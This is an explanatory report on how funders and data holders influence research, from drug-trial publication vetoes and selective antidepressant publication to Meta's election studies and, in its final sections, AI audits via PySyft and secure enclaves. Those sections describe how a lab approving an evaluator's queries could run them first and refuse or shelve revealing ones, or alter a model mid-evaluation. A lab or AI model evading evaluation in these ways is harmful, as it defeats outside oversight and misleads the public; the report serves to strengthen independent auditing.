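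Investigators disagreed about who was at fault. A review for the hospital, led by Arnold Naimark, blamed Olivieri for failing to protect her patients adequately and pointed to confidentiality clauses in her separate consulting contract with Apotex. The hospital referred her to the provincial medical regulator, which found that her care had met a reasonable standard in every area of concern. The CAUT inquiry, whose three members worked unpaid for two years, exonerated her in October 2001. According to CAUT's *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry*, the inquiry faulted Apotex for trying to prevent disclosure of the drug's risks and to discredit her, and faulted the university and hospital for not supporting her effectively. The regulator, unlike a teachers' association such as CAUT, had no natural reason to side with a professor against a company.

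These cases show that sponsors have used such clauses against unwelcome findings, but not how often. They are famous because the researchers persisted and the findings came out. If a researcher signs a contract that gives the sponsor a veto, gets an unfavorable result and quietly moves on to the next project, outsiders don't hear about it.

### What happened to the evidence as a whole?

Published results of sponsored research look better than those of other research, as we would expect if sponsors' powers matter much. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable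 overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a type of product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The review had only four papers on harms, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 was too wide to show whether sponsored studies reported harms differently.

Lundh and colleagues also checked whether the sponsored studies were badly done. On most standard tests of quality, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments properly, they found no difference between sponsored studies and the others. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard tests cannot explain.

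Selective oversight would produce this pattern, with each study sound and the collection skewed, but other practices would too. A company can compare its drug with a low dose of a competitor's, or test it on the patients most likely to benefit, and then publish everything. It may also pay for large trials only when a drug already looks promising, in which case some of the difference is not bias. The review also found no difference between sponsored and other studies in the selective reporting of outcomes within studies, which counts a little against the idea that sponsors routinely trim articles. But the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often than those of other studies did (a ratio of 0.83). A sponsor who can comment on drafts has an obvious opportunity to cause this without changing any numbers.

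To isolate the effect of non-publication, a researcher needs a complete list of trials, including unpublished ones. Erick Turner and colleagues found such a list for antidepressants. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose staff judge each one independently. In 2008 Turner's team compared those judgements with what journals had published about 74 trials of 12 drugs. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* reports that the FDA had found 38 of the trials positive, and that all but one of these had been published. Of the other 36, 22 were unpublished, and most of the remaining 14 had been published in a form that made the drug look successful. A doctor who read every published article would have thought that more than nine in ten trials had succeeded, when the real figure was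 about half.

Selection was much stronger for some drugs than for others. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reuses the data, reports that the share of trials with unpublished results ranged from 0% for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 67% for bupropion. For all 12 drugs, the benefit was 10% to 41% smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals. Applying an average correction to every drug would therefore have understated the benefit of some and overstated the benefit of others.

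*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis for four newer drugs. In the table, a transparent article is one that agrees with the FDA's conclusion about the trial. The effect size is the difference between drug and placebo, measured in standard deviations of the depression score.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
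|---|---|---|
| Approved by the FDA | 1987–2002 | 2008–2013 |
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Trials the FDA judged positive | 38 | 15 |
| Other trials with a transparent article | 11% | 47% |
| Overstatement of the effect size in journals | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Reporting had improved, but the newer drugs' effect size was still 0.29 in the journals, compared with 0.24 in the FDA's data. One drug, vilazodone, accounts for much of the remaining problem. Its makers ran seven trials, five of them negative, and only the two positive ones appeared in journals.

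Turner and colleagues mention that new requirements to register trials and report their results came in between the older and newer groups of drugs. These requirements are a plausible cause of the improvement, but the newer trials were also about three times as large, and a company may find it harder to leave a trial of 440 patients unpublished than one of 150.

Antidepressant research is the clearest case of how control over publication can affect a body of evidence, but it is a less direct test of approval clauses, because a company that runs a trial itself can leave the results unpublished with or without a contract. Sometimes it does so out of indifference. *Barriers to publishing early phase clinical trials* (2025) reports interviews with cancer doctors, who described sponsors that had moved on to the next drug and would not spend money on writing up the last one. One doctor said that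 the contracts usually contained a commitment to publish, but that nobody could enforce it. According to SPIRIT, industry-funded trials are more likely to go unpublished, but some government-funded trials go unpublished too. The main cause appears to be that investigators or sponsors do not submit negative or null results, rather than that journals reject them.

*Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* (Ornelas, Pazini and colleagues, 2024) examined 82 articles from 2021 and 2022 on industry-funded trials and compared them by who held the publication rights. The conclusion favoured the drug in 47 of 58 articles (81%) where the sponsor controlled the data and publication, and in 14 of 22 (64%) where it did not. If the two groups were otherwise alike, sponsors would have to be blocking about six in ten unfavourable articles to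 produce that gap. But the ratio of the two percentages, 1.27, has a confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.79, so with this few trials there may be no real gap. Companies may also keep tighter control of the drugs they have most faith in, which could account for some of the difference.

The same study found a clearer difference in tone. Authors said that further research was needed in 68% of the articles where the sponsor lacked publication rights and in 26% of those where it had them. This result is statistically significant, though it was one of several comparisons. It suggests that readers should look for a sponsor's influence in which caveats published articles leave out, as well as in which articles go unpublished.

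There is useful, though limited, evidence that a company with power over publication does not always use it. In the survey *Attitudes and practices of public health academics towards research funding* (2020), some academics with money from for-profit organisations reported results unfavourable to the funder, and most of them said the results were still published without delay. The sample was not representative, and people whose work a company had suppressed might prefer not to discuss it.

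### Governments and food companies

Funders with no product to sell may also object to results. In August 2006 Bahareh Yazahmeidi and D'Arcy Holman surveyed public health academics at 17 Australian universities about governments that had commissioned their research or supplied its data. Holman's summary of the results reports that 64 of the 302 respondents (21%) said a government had suppressed their work, in 85 separate incidents. The most common methods were toning down the findings and delaying or forbidding publication. In about half of the cases, the researchers believed the government had acted because their work drew attention to failings in health services. By their account, the agency succeeded 87% of the time.

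Researchers with a grievance may have been more likely to reply to the survey. *Suppression clauses in university health research* (Kypri, 2015) reports a response rate of 46%, so if none of the academics who didn't reply had such an experience, the true share would be about 10%, which would still mean interference in a lot of research. The survey also couldn't establish which findings deserved to be toned down, because only the academics in each dispute answered it.

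In *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) asked researchers from 208 published trials of programmes to improve diet, exercise, sexual health and similar behaviours about seven kinds of pressure from funders over that trial alone. Of the 98 who answered these questions, 18 reported at least one kind. The most common kind, which nine reported, was a funder's reluctance to see unfavourable results published. Because the experiences of those who did not reply are unknown, the true share could be anywhere from 9% to 59%. Reports of pressure were most frequent, at 28%, among researchers funded by government bodies that mainly do something other than research, such as health departments and local councils. Nobody with industry funding reported any pressure.

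That last result offers little reassurance. The team found its authors through published trials, so a trial that a funder had suppressed completely would not appear in the survey. The question about reluctance is also vague, because it could cover funders who objected but still let the article appear, which does little harm.

A sponsor can keep research from informing a decision just by delaying publication, even if the research is sound. McCrabb and colleagues cite an inquiry by Stephen Sedley, a retired British judge, which found that Parliament had decided on minimum pricing for alcohol without key findings that the Department of Health had deliberately held back. The research was published only after the vote.

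It is unclear how common this is across countries. *How governments influence public health research* (Senior, Teimouri and colleagues, 2025) searched 6,890 documents and found only 17 that described governments influencing the public health research they fund. Most of the 17 came from Britain or Australia. Those two countries may have an unusual problem, or researchers there may just have looked for it.

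*Always read the small print* (Steele, Ruskin and colleagues, 2019) examines five research agreements between Coca-Cola and universities in the United States and Canada. The agreements came from 87,013 pages that a campaign group had obtained through freedom of information requests. Coca-Cola says publicly that it has no right to prevent the publication of research it funds. On a narrow reading, the agreements largely support this claim. The company could comment on drafts, but the researchers could reject its comments unless they concerned confidential information. One agreement allowed it to delay publication by up to 120 days to protect a patent or other proprietary interests.

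A 2012 agreement for a study of drinks and exercise at a Louisiana State University research centre allowed Coca-Cola to end the work early without giving a reason. The centre would then have to stop, return the company's data and hand over all work in progress. Until the researchers had delivered their final report to Coca-Cola, they also needed its written approval to publish. A company that disliked how a study was going could therefore end it before there was a report, without needing a right to block publication. METR's agreement with the four AI companies had a similar gap, because any of them could withdraw without the public knowing.

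Steele and colleagues found no evidence that Coca-Cola had used these clauses to suppress a result. They found that researchers on another project had heard nothing from the company for months and concluded that it had dropped the programme, but nothing suggests that unwelcome findings were the reason. The five agreements are too few to generalise from, and all predate the principles for research funding that the company published in 2016. One of the study's authors also helps to run the campaign group. *Coca-Cola contracts could allow it to "quash" unfavourable research findings* (Mahase, 2019) reports that Coca-Cola responded by repeating that it has no right to prevent publication and does not make funding depend on the outcome.

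Researchers who accepted industry funding sometimes make a good case for it. *International Study of Childhood Obesity, Lifestyle and the Environment (ISCOLE)*, which Coca-Cola funded through the same Louisiana centre, states that the company had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish, beyond requiring that the study be global. The researchers appointed an outside advisory board to oversee the sponsor's role and published their methods. *Nature of the evidence base and approaches to guide nutrition interventions* (2024) maintains that most university contracts with industry now allow publication whatever the outcome.

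Freedom to publish does not make the results neutral, however. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research* (2026) reviewed 500 papers and found that those with ties to the meat industry had 16 times the odds of a favourable conclusion, after allowing for the type and quality of the study. This is a large gap, but it does not mean that favourable conclusions were 16 times as common. If 20% of independent papers were favourable, 80% of industry-linked papers would be. Rights of approval are unlikely to explain most of a gap that large. An industry can get favourable papers more simply by choosing which questions and researchers to fund.

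Sponsors sometimes give up a veto when a researcher objects. Coca-Cola's draft agreement with the University of Toronto gave the company the right to approve or reject any communication about the grant or the work it funded. The researcher John Sievenpiper pointed out that this was very restrictive for a supposedly unrestricted grant, and after some correspondence the company settled for a promise to consult in good faith.

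An Australian state government agency awarded Kypros Kypri, a public health researcher, less than 50,000 dollars for a pilot study on drinking among hospital patients. The draft contract barred him from publishing anything without the agency's written approval and allowed the agency to end the project at any time. He proposed to give 28 days' notice of publication instead. The agency replied that he was free to give up the grant, and told him by telephone that this was its standard contract and nobody had complained before. His university's legal office thought it "a nice clear contract" and, in his view, would have signed it if he had not objected.

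After several months the agency accepted all his changes, said the termination clause had been left in from another contract by mistake, and stressed that none of this set a precedent. Kypri thinks he could hold out because no existing employee's salary depended on the money. The study was also uncontroversial, so neither side had much reason to expect the agency to want to block it.

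## What happens when data holders decide which studies may run?

Drug companies and Facebook have both had the power to stop outside researchers' analyses before there were results to publish, and some record remains of how each used it.

### How a request for trial data travels

When a drug trial ends, its sponsor has a file on every patient. A researcher who wants to check the published article, or to test whether the drug works as well in older patients, usually needs those files, with names and other identifying details removed. Since 2013, researchers have been able to request them through online platforms.

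*Review of Requests* describes how ClinicalStudyDataRequest (CSDR), which a group of drug companies shares, handles proposals. Staff at the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, check that the form is complete, that the team includes a statistician and that the researchers plan to publish. The sponsor then checks that the patients' consent covers the study and that the data can support it. The sponsor may also decline a study that competes with its own publication plan, and some sponsors may, in exceptional cases, decline because of a conflict of interest or a competitive risk. An independent panel sees only the proposals that get past the sponsor. It judges their scientific merit, the team's qualifications and the publication plan, and researchers cannot appeal.

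Vivli, a larger platform with 59 data contributors, works in much the same way, except that contributors can choose whether to use its independent panel. Under Vivli's *Independent Review Panel Charter* (2025), a contributor that uses the panel cannot overturn its decisions or influence its members. But the charter also lets some contributors decline requests that do not meet their own criteria for sharing data, so the panel's independence does not help a researcher whose proposal the company has already declined.

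The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) project, which mainly handles trials by Johnson & Johnson, gives the company less power. Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues (2018) explain in *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* that Yale's team makes the final decision on every request. The company reviews each proposal without knowing who sent it. It checks whether the data exist and whether it can remove patients' identities, and notes any similar analysis of its own. Several of them work for companies that have shared data through YODA and have paid all of its costs, so the account comes partly from the people under scrutiny. But Yale posts the proposals, the company's assessments and its own decisions, so outsiders can check much of it.

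On all of these platforms, a company can point out that it is already working on a similar question. This can end the request at CSDR and Vivli, but not at YODA. There, the researcher hears about the overlap and decides whether to go ahead, according to Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*, a guide updated in January 2026. The blinding is a weaker protection, because it hides the researcher's name but not the question. A company can't single out a critic it dislikes, but it can still recognise a proposal that might embarrass it.

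Companies that share data through CSDR and YODA have kept some control over which questions researchers may study, but they have given up most of their control over publication. Once a study is approved, its terms are nearly the opposite of Betty Dong's contract for the Synthroid study, which barred her from publishing without the sponsor's consent. CSDR's *Data Sharing Agreement* requires researchers to publish in a scientific journal within a year of finishing the analysis. YODA also requires researchers to make their findings public, and it posts a summary whether or not a journal accepts the findings.

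### How often do companies refuse?

Unlike most data holders, the platforms publish totals. The figures below come from CSDR's *Metrics* page, from Vivli, and from Ross and colleagues, who cover only YODA's Johnson & Johnson trials.

| | CSDR, to April 2024 | Vivli, to October 2026 | YODA, to August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests submitted | 757 | 2,233 | 100 |
| Approved | 484 | 1,054 | 90 |
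| Refused | 117 | 281 | 0 |
| Withdrawn or abandoned | 151 | 865 | 8 |

The columns are not quite comparable. CSDR's 117 includes proposals that the panel asked researchers to revise and resubmit. Vivli's categories overlap, since they and the requests still in progress add up to more than the total. YODA's zero makes it look slightly more permissive than it was, because its reviewers sent 36 of the 100 proposals back for revision and two of those never returned. Johnson & Johnson's later *Ten years of YODA* (2024) reports 433 approved proposals but gives no figure for refusals.

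At CSDR, sponsors refuse most often before a proposal is submitted, when a researcher who wants a trial that isn't on the site must ask the sponsor whether it can be added. By September 2022, researchers had asked about 1,791 unlisted trials and sponsors had refused 1,034 of them (58%). GSK refused 28% and Eisai 91%. This gap probably has more to do with company policy, and with how old or well documented the trials are, than with the researchers' questions. If these enquiries are left out, the independent panel looks stricter than the sponsors. It rejected 91 of the 593 proposals it received (15%), whereas the earlier checks, by the Wellcome Trust and the sponsors together, rejected 26 of 757 (3%).

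YODA has the same early gate. Of 207 unlisted trials that researchers had asked about by 2018, 83 were unavailable, mostly because they were still running or had recently finished, fell outside the agreed scope, or tested a product that regulators had not yet approved. In 11 cases, a business partner of the company had not agreed to share. These reasons are ordinary, but only the company can check them, and Yale's authority over requests does not help a researcher whose trial never becomes available.

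Vivli also publishes a list of refusals with the company, the title of the proposal and the reason. In the April 2026 version, the most common reason is legal, contractual or consent restrictions, with more than 70 entries, about half of them from Roche. Another 25 entries list competition with the company's own publication plan, 16 a commercial or litigious aim, and 15 a conflict of interest or competitive risk. Only ten list a reasonable likelihood that someone could identify a patient, although privacy may also be behind some of the legal and consent restrictions.

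Some of the refused proposals concerned side effects. Bayer turned down two studies of how its drug finerenone affects potassium levels, one of which also covered worsening kidney function. AstraZeneca turned down a study of lung inflammation in patients treated with its cancer drug durvalumab. In all three cases, the company said the study would compete with its own publication plan. The refusals may be innocent, since the company's scientists might have been about to publish the same analysis. Outsiders can check this reason later by looking for the article.

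Companies may give different reasons for refusing the same proposal. One team wanted to study which patients respond better to antidepressants than to placebo. GSK withheld nine trials, saying the study competed with its publication plan, and Pfizer withheld 16, saying the study was commercial or litigious and out of scope. Both may have applied their own rules correctly, but the team did not get data from 25 trials in a field where selective publication had already distorted the evidence.

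The oddest entry on Vivli's list concerns Pompe disease, a rare inherited muscle disorder. Researchers requested data from two Sanofi trials to assess whether enzyme replacement therapy is effective and worth its cost, compared with supportive care. The request was refused on the grounds that the proposal was not in the best interests of patients. The list does not show whether Sanofi or a panel made that judgement. Sanofi sells such a therapy, and a finding of poor value could lead to patients losing their treatment and Sanofi losing sales, so the stated reason does not show which of these the refusal was meant to prevent.

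As in the earlier worked example, refusals bias the evidence in the companies' favour only if companies refuse revealing analyses more often than harmless ones. Nobody knows what the refused analyses would have found, so none of this establishes that such a bias exists.

Withdrawals are even harder to interpret. Researchers have withdrawn 865 requests at Vivli, about three times as many as the platform has recorded as denied. Some must have run out of money or time, and others may have expected a denial. Ross and colleagues give reasons for YODA's eight withdrawn or closed requests: the data could not answer the question, the researchers could not download the data as they wished, they stopped replying, or they lacked resources. None of these looks like a disguised refusal, but eight requests are few, and they come from the platform where the company has least power, so they are a poor guide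 to the withdrawals at Vivli.

### Independence by permission

Drug companies usually receive proposals from researchers they do not work with. For the 2020 US presidential election, researchers at Facebook (now Meta) instead worked with outside academics on about 17 papers examining how Facebook and Instagram affected users' politics. The first four appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

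Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's official observer, followed more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He concluded in *Science* that the studies were "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking", but that the academics had "independence by permission" and the project was not a model for others. He explained his reasons to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

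The academics controlled the design of the studies. One of them, Andrew Guess of Princeton, said he helped decide which data to collect, which questions to ask and how to design the experiments (Princeton SPIA, 2023). But Meta could refuse on legal or privacy grounds. Some academics wanted to invent new features and test whether these made users less polarised or better informed. Meta would only let them vary what already existed, for example by paying people to leave Facebook for a while or by showing them posts in chronological order. The studies could therefore test whether Facebook's existing features did harm, but not whether a better design was available, which may be the more useful question for a regulator.

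Meta paid for the research, and its staff ran the analyses. The academics could have had the raw data if they had become temporary employees, as academics who work with platforms often do, but they wanted no financial tie to the company and took none of its money. Without the raw data, they checked code and watched over a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it.

The academics had the final say on how to interpret the results and frame each paper. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) described them as having "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". That seems close to fair as a description of the writing. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* reports that Wagner thought Meta had mostly kept its promises, though he found weaknesses in the stages before the writing.

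The academics had to know what to ask for. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. Academics working on one paper wanted data on who followed whom, and Meta told them no. After *Science* had accepted the paper, one of them remarked that such data would have been useful. A Meta researcher replied that network data would have been possible, and that another team on the project was using a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. He also saw Meta's researchers offer plenty of help with methods, so if they were reticent, they seem to have been so only about access to data.

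Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers told Wagner that they expected the experiments on users' feeds to show the smallest effects, and recommended finishing those first. The academics agreed. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* quotes Wagner's suspicious reading of this, in which the big news would be that Facebook did too little harm to need new rules. Wagner also gave Hendrix an innocent reading, that experiments are quicker to analyse and leading journals like them. A later paper from the project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political adverts from some users' feeds for six weeks and again found no detectable effects on knowledge, polarisation or turnout. This is slight evidence against the idea that Meta had put all the reassuring results first, though it was another experiment on feeds,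 the kind of study Meta had expected to show little.

Meta could influence how the public heard about the papers without controlling the papers themselves. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the papers added to research showing little evidence that Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner and the editors of *Science* thought Clegg's claims went too far. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers came out, but held it back after the academics objected.

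### A change to the feed during the study

Wagner's criticisms concern what the academics could ask and see. A different problem emerged a year later with one of the first papers. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared consenting users who were moved to a feed that showed the newest posts first with others who kept the usual algorithm. Users of the chronological feed saw more material from untrustworthy sources, which made Facebook's algorithm look like a mild protection against misinformation.

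Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Facebook had made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to slow the spread of false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, they showed that these changes reduced the misinformation seen by users who had kept the algorithm, and argued that readers might wrongly apply the result to Facebook in normal times.

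Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of the posts in Facebook's usual feed come from untrustworthy sources, compared with 8% in a chronological feed, and that emergency measures cut the usual feed's share to 6%. A study carried out during the emergency will correctly find that the algorithm shows people less untrustworthy material than a chronological feed does, but for the rest of the year it shows them more.

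Bagchi and colleagues showed that the comparison covered an unusual period and that the paper had not taken this into account, but they did not prove that the real result would reverse in this way. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports that *Science* published the criticism alongside an editorial in which the journal's editors accepted that the emergency measures might have swayed the paper's conclusions. Guess (2024) published a correction that December.

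In the academics' defence, they assigned users to the two feeds at random, so the comparison was sound for the feeds that existed at the time. There is also no sign that Facebook changed the algorithm to influence the study, and it had an obvious reason to act after a disputed election. But Meta's assurance about intellectual independence does not answer this criticism, because the company controlled the algorithm they were studying, even though the academics chose the question and wrote up the results. An AI lab could cause the same problem, without refusing any queries, by updating a model or its safeguards halfway through an evaluation.

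### Half of the users were missing

Facebook's earlier partnership with academics went wrong in a simpler way. Social Science One, a consortium founded in 2018, arranged for researchers to use data on web links shared on Facebook. King and Persily, who announced the release, said the dataset contained more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million links, including how many people viewed and shared each one and whether fact-checkers had examined it. Academics applied through the consortium, under its *Request for Proposals*, to study social media's effect on democracy.

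In September 2021, Facebook told the researchers that the US data was wrong. It left out users with no detectable political leanings, roughly half of Facebook's US users. *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021) reports that researchers had been using the data for two years. According to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*, the error affected an unknown number of academic papers, but data from other countries was sound.

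The size of the distortion depends on how much the missing users differed from the rest. If politically engaged users saw ten false stories a month and everyone else saw two, a researcher with the flawed data would have reported an average of ten instead of six, making Facebook look worse than it was. The direction of the distortion may have varied from paper to paper, but there is no obvious reason to think the omission, which Facebook called a technical error, made the company look better. Researchers who rely on a data holder can be misled even when the data holder gains nothing by it.

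ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* recounts how Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the flaw in the data Facebook gave researchers by comparing it with a report on popular posts that the company had published that August. He could make the comparison only because Facebook had published the report for other reasons. Neither a stricter review of proposals nor a guarantee of free publication would have caught the flaw.

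The same dataset also included only links that users had shared publicly more than 100 times. Facebook had disclosed this cut-off from the start, so researchers could investigate its effects. A 2021 research note by Jennifer Allen and colleagues compared the dataset with other data and found that the cut-off distorted even basic statistics. A few weeks after the note appeared, Facebook announced that users were missing from the dataset, and the team had to redo its work. According to the note's addendum, Facebook's staff invited the team to use the corrected data, and the two groups' new results matched. Facebook handled this part well, but the outside team still depended on Facebook for the correction.

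### Why refused questions are hard to study

In all these cases, researchers had a good deal of freedom to publish. Trial data platforms oblige them to publish, and Meta let the academics frame their own papers. The companies' remaining influence came from deciding which trials were available, which experiments were possible and what was in the data. So a company could keep a promise never to block a report and still have a large effect on what the public learns.

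Approving questions is also easier to defend as necessary than vetoing reports, because someone has to check before the analysis begins whether patients consented to the study or whether the data contain the right measurements. The company often knows this best. YODA's experience suggests that the company can supply this information without making the decision, at least when an outside body can tell whether the data lack a needed variable or the company simply finds the question inconvenient.

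There is much less evidence on refused questions than on suppressed results. Erick Turner's team could measure how selectively companies had published antidepressant trials because the FDA already had the result of every trial. No regulator has comparable results for refused analyses, because those analyses never ran. Vivli's list does show what researchers asked for, and someone could check whether the companies ever published the competing work they cited. YODA lists trials that were once unavailable and that the company has since released. Researchers could run the delayed analyses and see whether the results are worse for the drugs than those from trials that were available from the beginning.

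Platform research lacks even this. The European Union has given researchers a legal right to request some platform data, but the 2020 project depended on Meta's consent. The best account of what Meta refused comes from one observer, Wagner, who sat through hundreds of meetings, read the drafts and interviewed both sides. Even Wagner could not establish whether the network data was missing because of a refusal or a misunderstanding.

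## How does an AI audit work when the lab approves the evaluator's code?

Michael Wagner had to use meetings and interviews to piece together what Meta had refused. An audit can also use software that puts every request through the same steps. The Dailymotion researchers used PySyft, OpenMined's free Python library, which lets an outsider run code on a dataset or model without receiving a copy of it. OpenMined has since tried PySyft with EleutherAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two government AI safety institutes. In all of these pilots, the owner of the data or model could refuse requests, and OpenMined's manuals and reports describe in some detail what the owner can see when deciding.

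### From mock data to a released result

The owner first puts the private data on a server it controls, along with a mock version that has the same structure but invented contents. The researcher can see only the mock version, and uses it to write and test code. The owner has already limited the audit, because the code can analyse only what is on the server. If a video platform uploads how often it recommended each video but not the viewers' ages, the researcher cannot measure what it recommends to teenagers, and the platform never has to refuse a request to do so.

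The researcher then submits the code with a description of its purpose. OpenMined's *Part 4*, the chapter of the PySyft manual on reviewing requests, gives an invented example in which a researcher called Rachel sends a request to Owen, a data owner at a cancer research centre. Owen can see Rachel's name, email address and institution, her project's purpose, the data she wants and all of her code. He could reject the request because of who she is, what she is asking or how she plans to answer it. The drug company that reviews proposals for YODA, by contrast, sees the research question but not the researcher's name.

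Owen reads the code and runs it, first on the mock data and then on the real data. Rachel's code trains a simple statistical model to classify breast cancer data and measures its accuracy on cases it has not seen. The accuracy is 59% on the mock data and 97% on the real data, so Rachel could not have guessed the result from her own tests. Owen approves the request only after seeing the 97%, and Rachel can then retrieve the result.

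Running a query before deciding whether to approve it is sensible, because Owen can check that the result doesn't reveal anything about a patient. But it also lets an owner base the decision on the answer. The lab in the earlier example had to guess which queries would reveal a problem, and identified only 15 of the 20. A lab that runs all 100 before deciding can refuse exactly those 20, and the evaluator will then report no problems. Query approval then works much like a veto over publication, except that the evaluator never learns what the result was.

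An owner can also leave a request unanswered. According to OpenMined's *Requests API (.requests)*, a PySyft request is approved, denied or pending, so a lab can avoid the result of an awkward request without denying it, by leaving it pending until after a launch.

Even so, PySyft gives researchers more freedom than an interface that answers only a fixed set of questions. *OpenMined*, a profile of the system on the British government's website, points out that a company can design such an interface to support only the audits it finds acceptable, then refuse any others because of the cost. With PySyft, researchers can submit any analysis they can write in Python, and the owner has to decide whether to approve it.

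### What could go wrong if nobody read the code?

A lab takes a risk if it runs an outsider's code without reading it. Code described as calculating an average score could instead return a thousand users' conversations, or the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are in effect the model. It could also delete files or open a connection to another computer. OpenMined tells data owners to look out for malicious code and to check each request against their own rules on releasing data.

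Code written in good faith can also leak private information. Suppose a researcher asks for the average viewing time of all 1,000 users in a dataset, and the answer is 3 hours a day. A second query leaves out one user, Anna, and gives an average of 2.995 hours for the other 999. Anyone with both answers can work out that Anna watches for about 8 hours a day. A reviewer who considered each query separately would probably approve both, because each looks harmless by itself.

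Other defences work better than reading the code for some risks. The studies of Dailymotion and LinkedIn under the Christchurch Call also used differential privacy, which adds random noise to each answer so that no answer depends noticeably on one person. Noise of about a hundredth of an hour would hide Anna's habits and hardly affect the average. A limit on the size of results can protect a model's weights. A model with eight billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 16 gigabytes, so an evaluator limited to one kilobyte per query would need 16 million queries to copy it. The same limit does little for personal data, because a kilobyte can easily hold a password or a diagnosis.

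Such limits apply whether or not the lab likes the question. The more risk they remove, the less reason the lab has to judge each question itself. A reviewer with no stake in the answer could check most of the remaining risk.

### The first two deployments

The Christchurch Call is a coalition of governments, online companies and civil society groups formed after the 2019 terrorist attacks in Christchurch, New Zealand. For its 2023 pilot, Dailymotion uploaded data linking each video's title, tags and other details to how strongly the algorithm recommended it.

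The researchers found that Dailymotion's algorithm did not disproportionately favour suggestive videos, which was good news for the company. The project also produced a less flattering finding. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations, and that LinkedIn's algorithm spread content more evenly. This is slight evidence that Dailymotion didn't block everything that might make it look bad, though most users of video sites would already expect a few videos to get most of the attention.

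OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes the next pilot, in which an evaluator wanted to know whether a language model's training data contained information on a soil bacterium, the flu virus and the respiratory virus RSV. These stood in for more dangerous pathogens. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, played the lab. It held more than 200,000 documents that the evaluator could not read, and it could approve the evaluator's search code or ask for changes. The search flagged about 60 documents. EleutherAI inspected the results before releasing only a summary to the evaluator.

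A summary can show whether the data contains such material, but this search made many mistakes. For RSV, it found 60% of the relevant documents, and only 11% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The organisers could measure this because they already knew which documents were relevant. In a real audit, only the lab could open the flagged documents. If the evaluator reported 60 dangerous documents, the lab might reply that 53 were false alarms, and the evaluator couldn't check. EleutherAI suggests that a developer could release a sample of documents in such cases, but that would again be the developer's decision. It also advises evaluators to measure the accuracy of their methods before using them on data they can't see.

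The evaluator also had to trust that the approved code had run and that it had used the right documents. EleutherAI and OpenMined left that problem to future work.

### What an enclave can prove

A secure enclave solves part of the problem. It is a hardware-isolated part of a computer that runs agreed code on data the computer's operator cannot read. In 2024 OpenMined tried one with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied biology questions. The aim was for neither side to see what the other had supplied.

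This was a rehearsal, so it used a model and questions that were already public: GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five rows of a dataset called CAMEL Biology. According to Beers and Toner, Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, though not the data the code used. Each side had to approve and sign the code, along with rules on what could go into the enclave, what could come out and how the code would run. The enclave then ran the code, sent the result to the researcher who had started the evaluation, and shut down.

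Each side could check the enclave's software through hardware attestation, a signed proof of exactly which code the enclave ran. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on a later trial with Google, explains how this works. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature. As the enclave starts, it calculates a fingerprint, called a hash, of each piece of software it loads. The hash changes if anyone alters even one character of the software. The chip signs the hashes together with a random number that the user has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old proof as a new one.

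The user then compares the fingerprints with those of the software they expect. If the source code is public, they can build the software themselves and check whether it produces the same fingerprints. They send in their data only if everything matches. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops.

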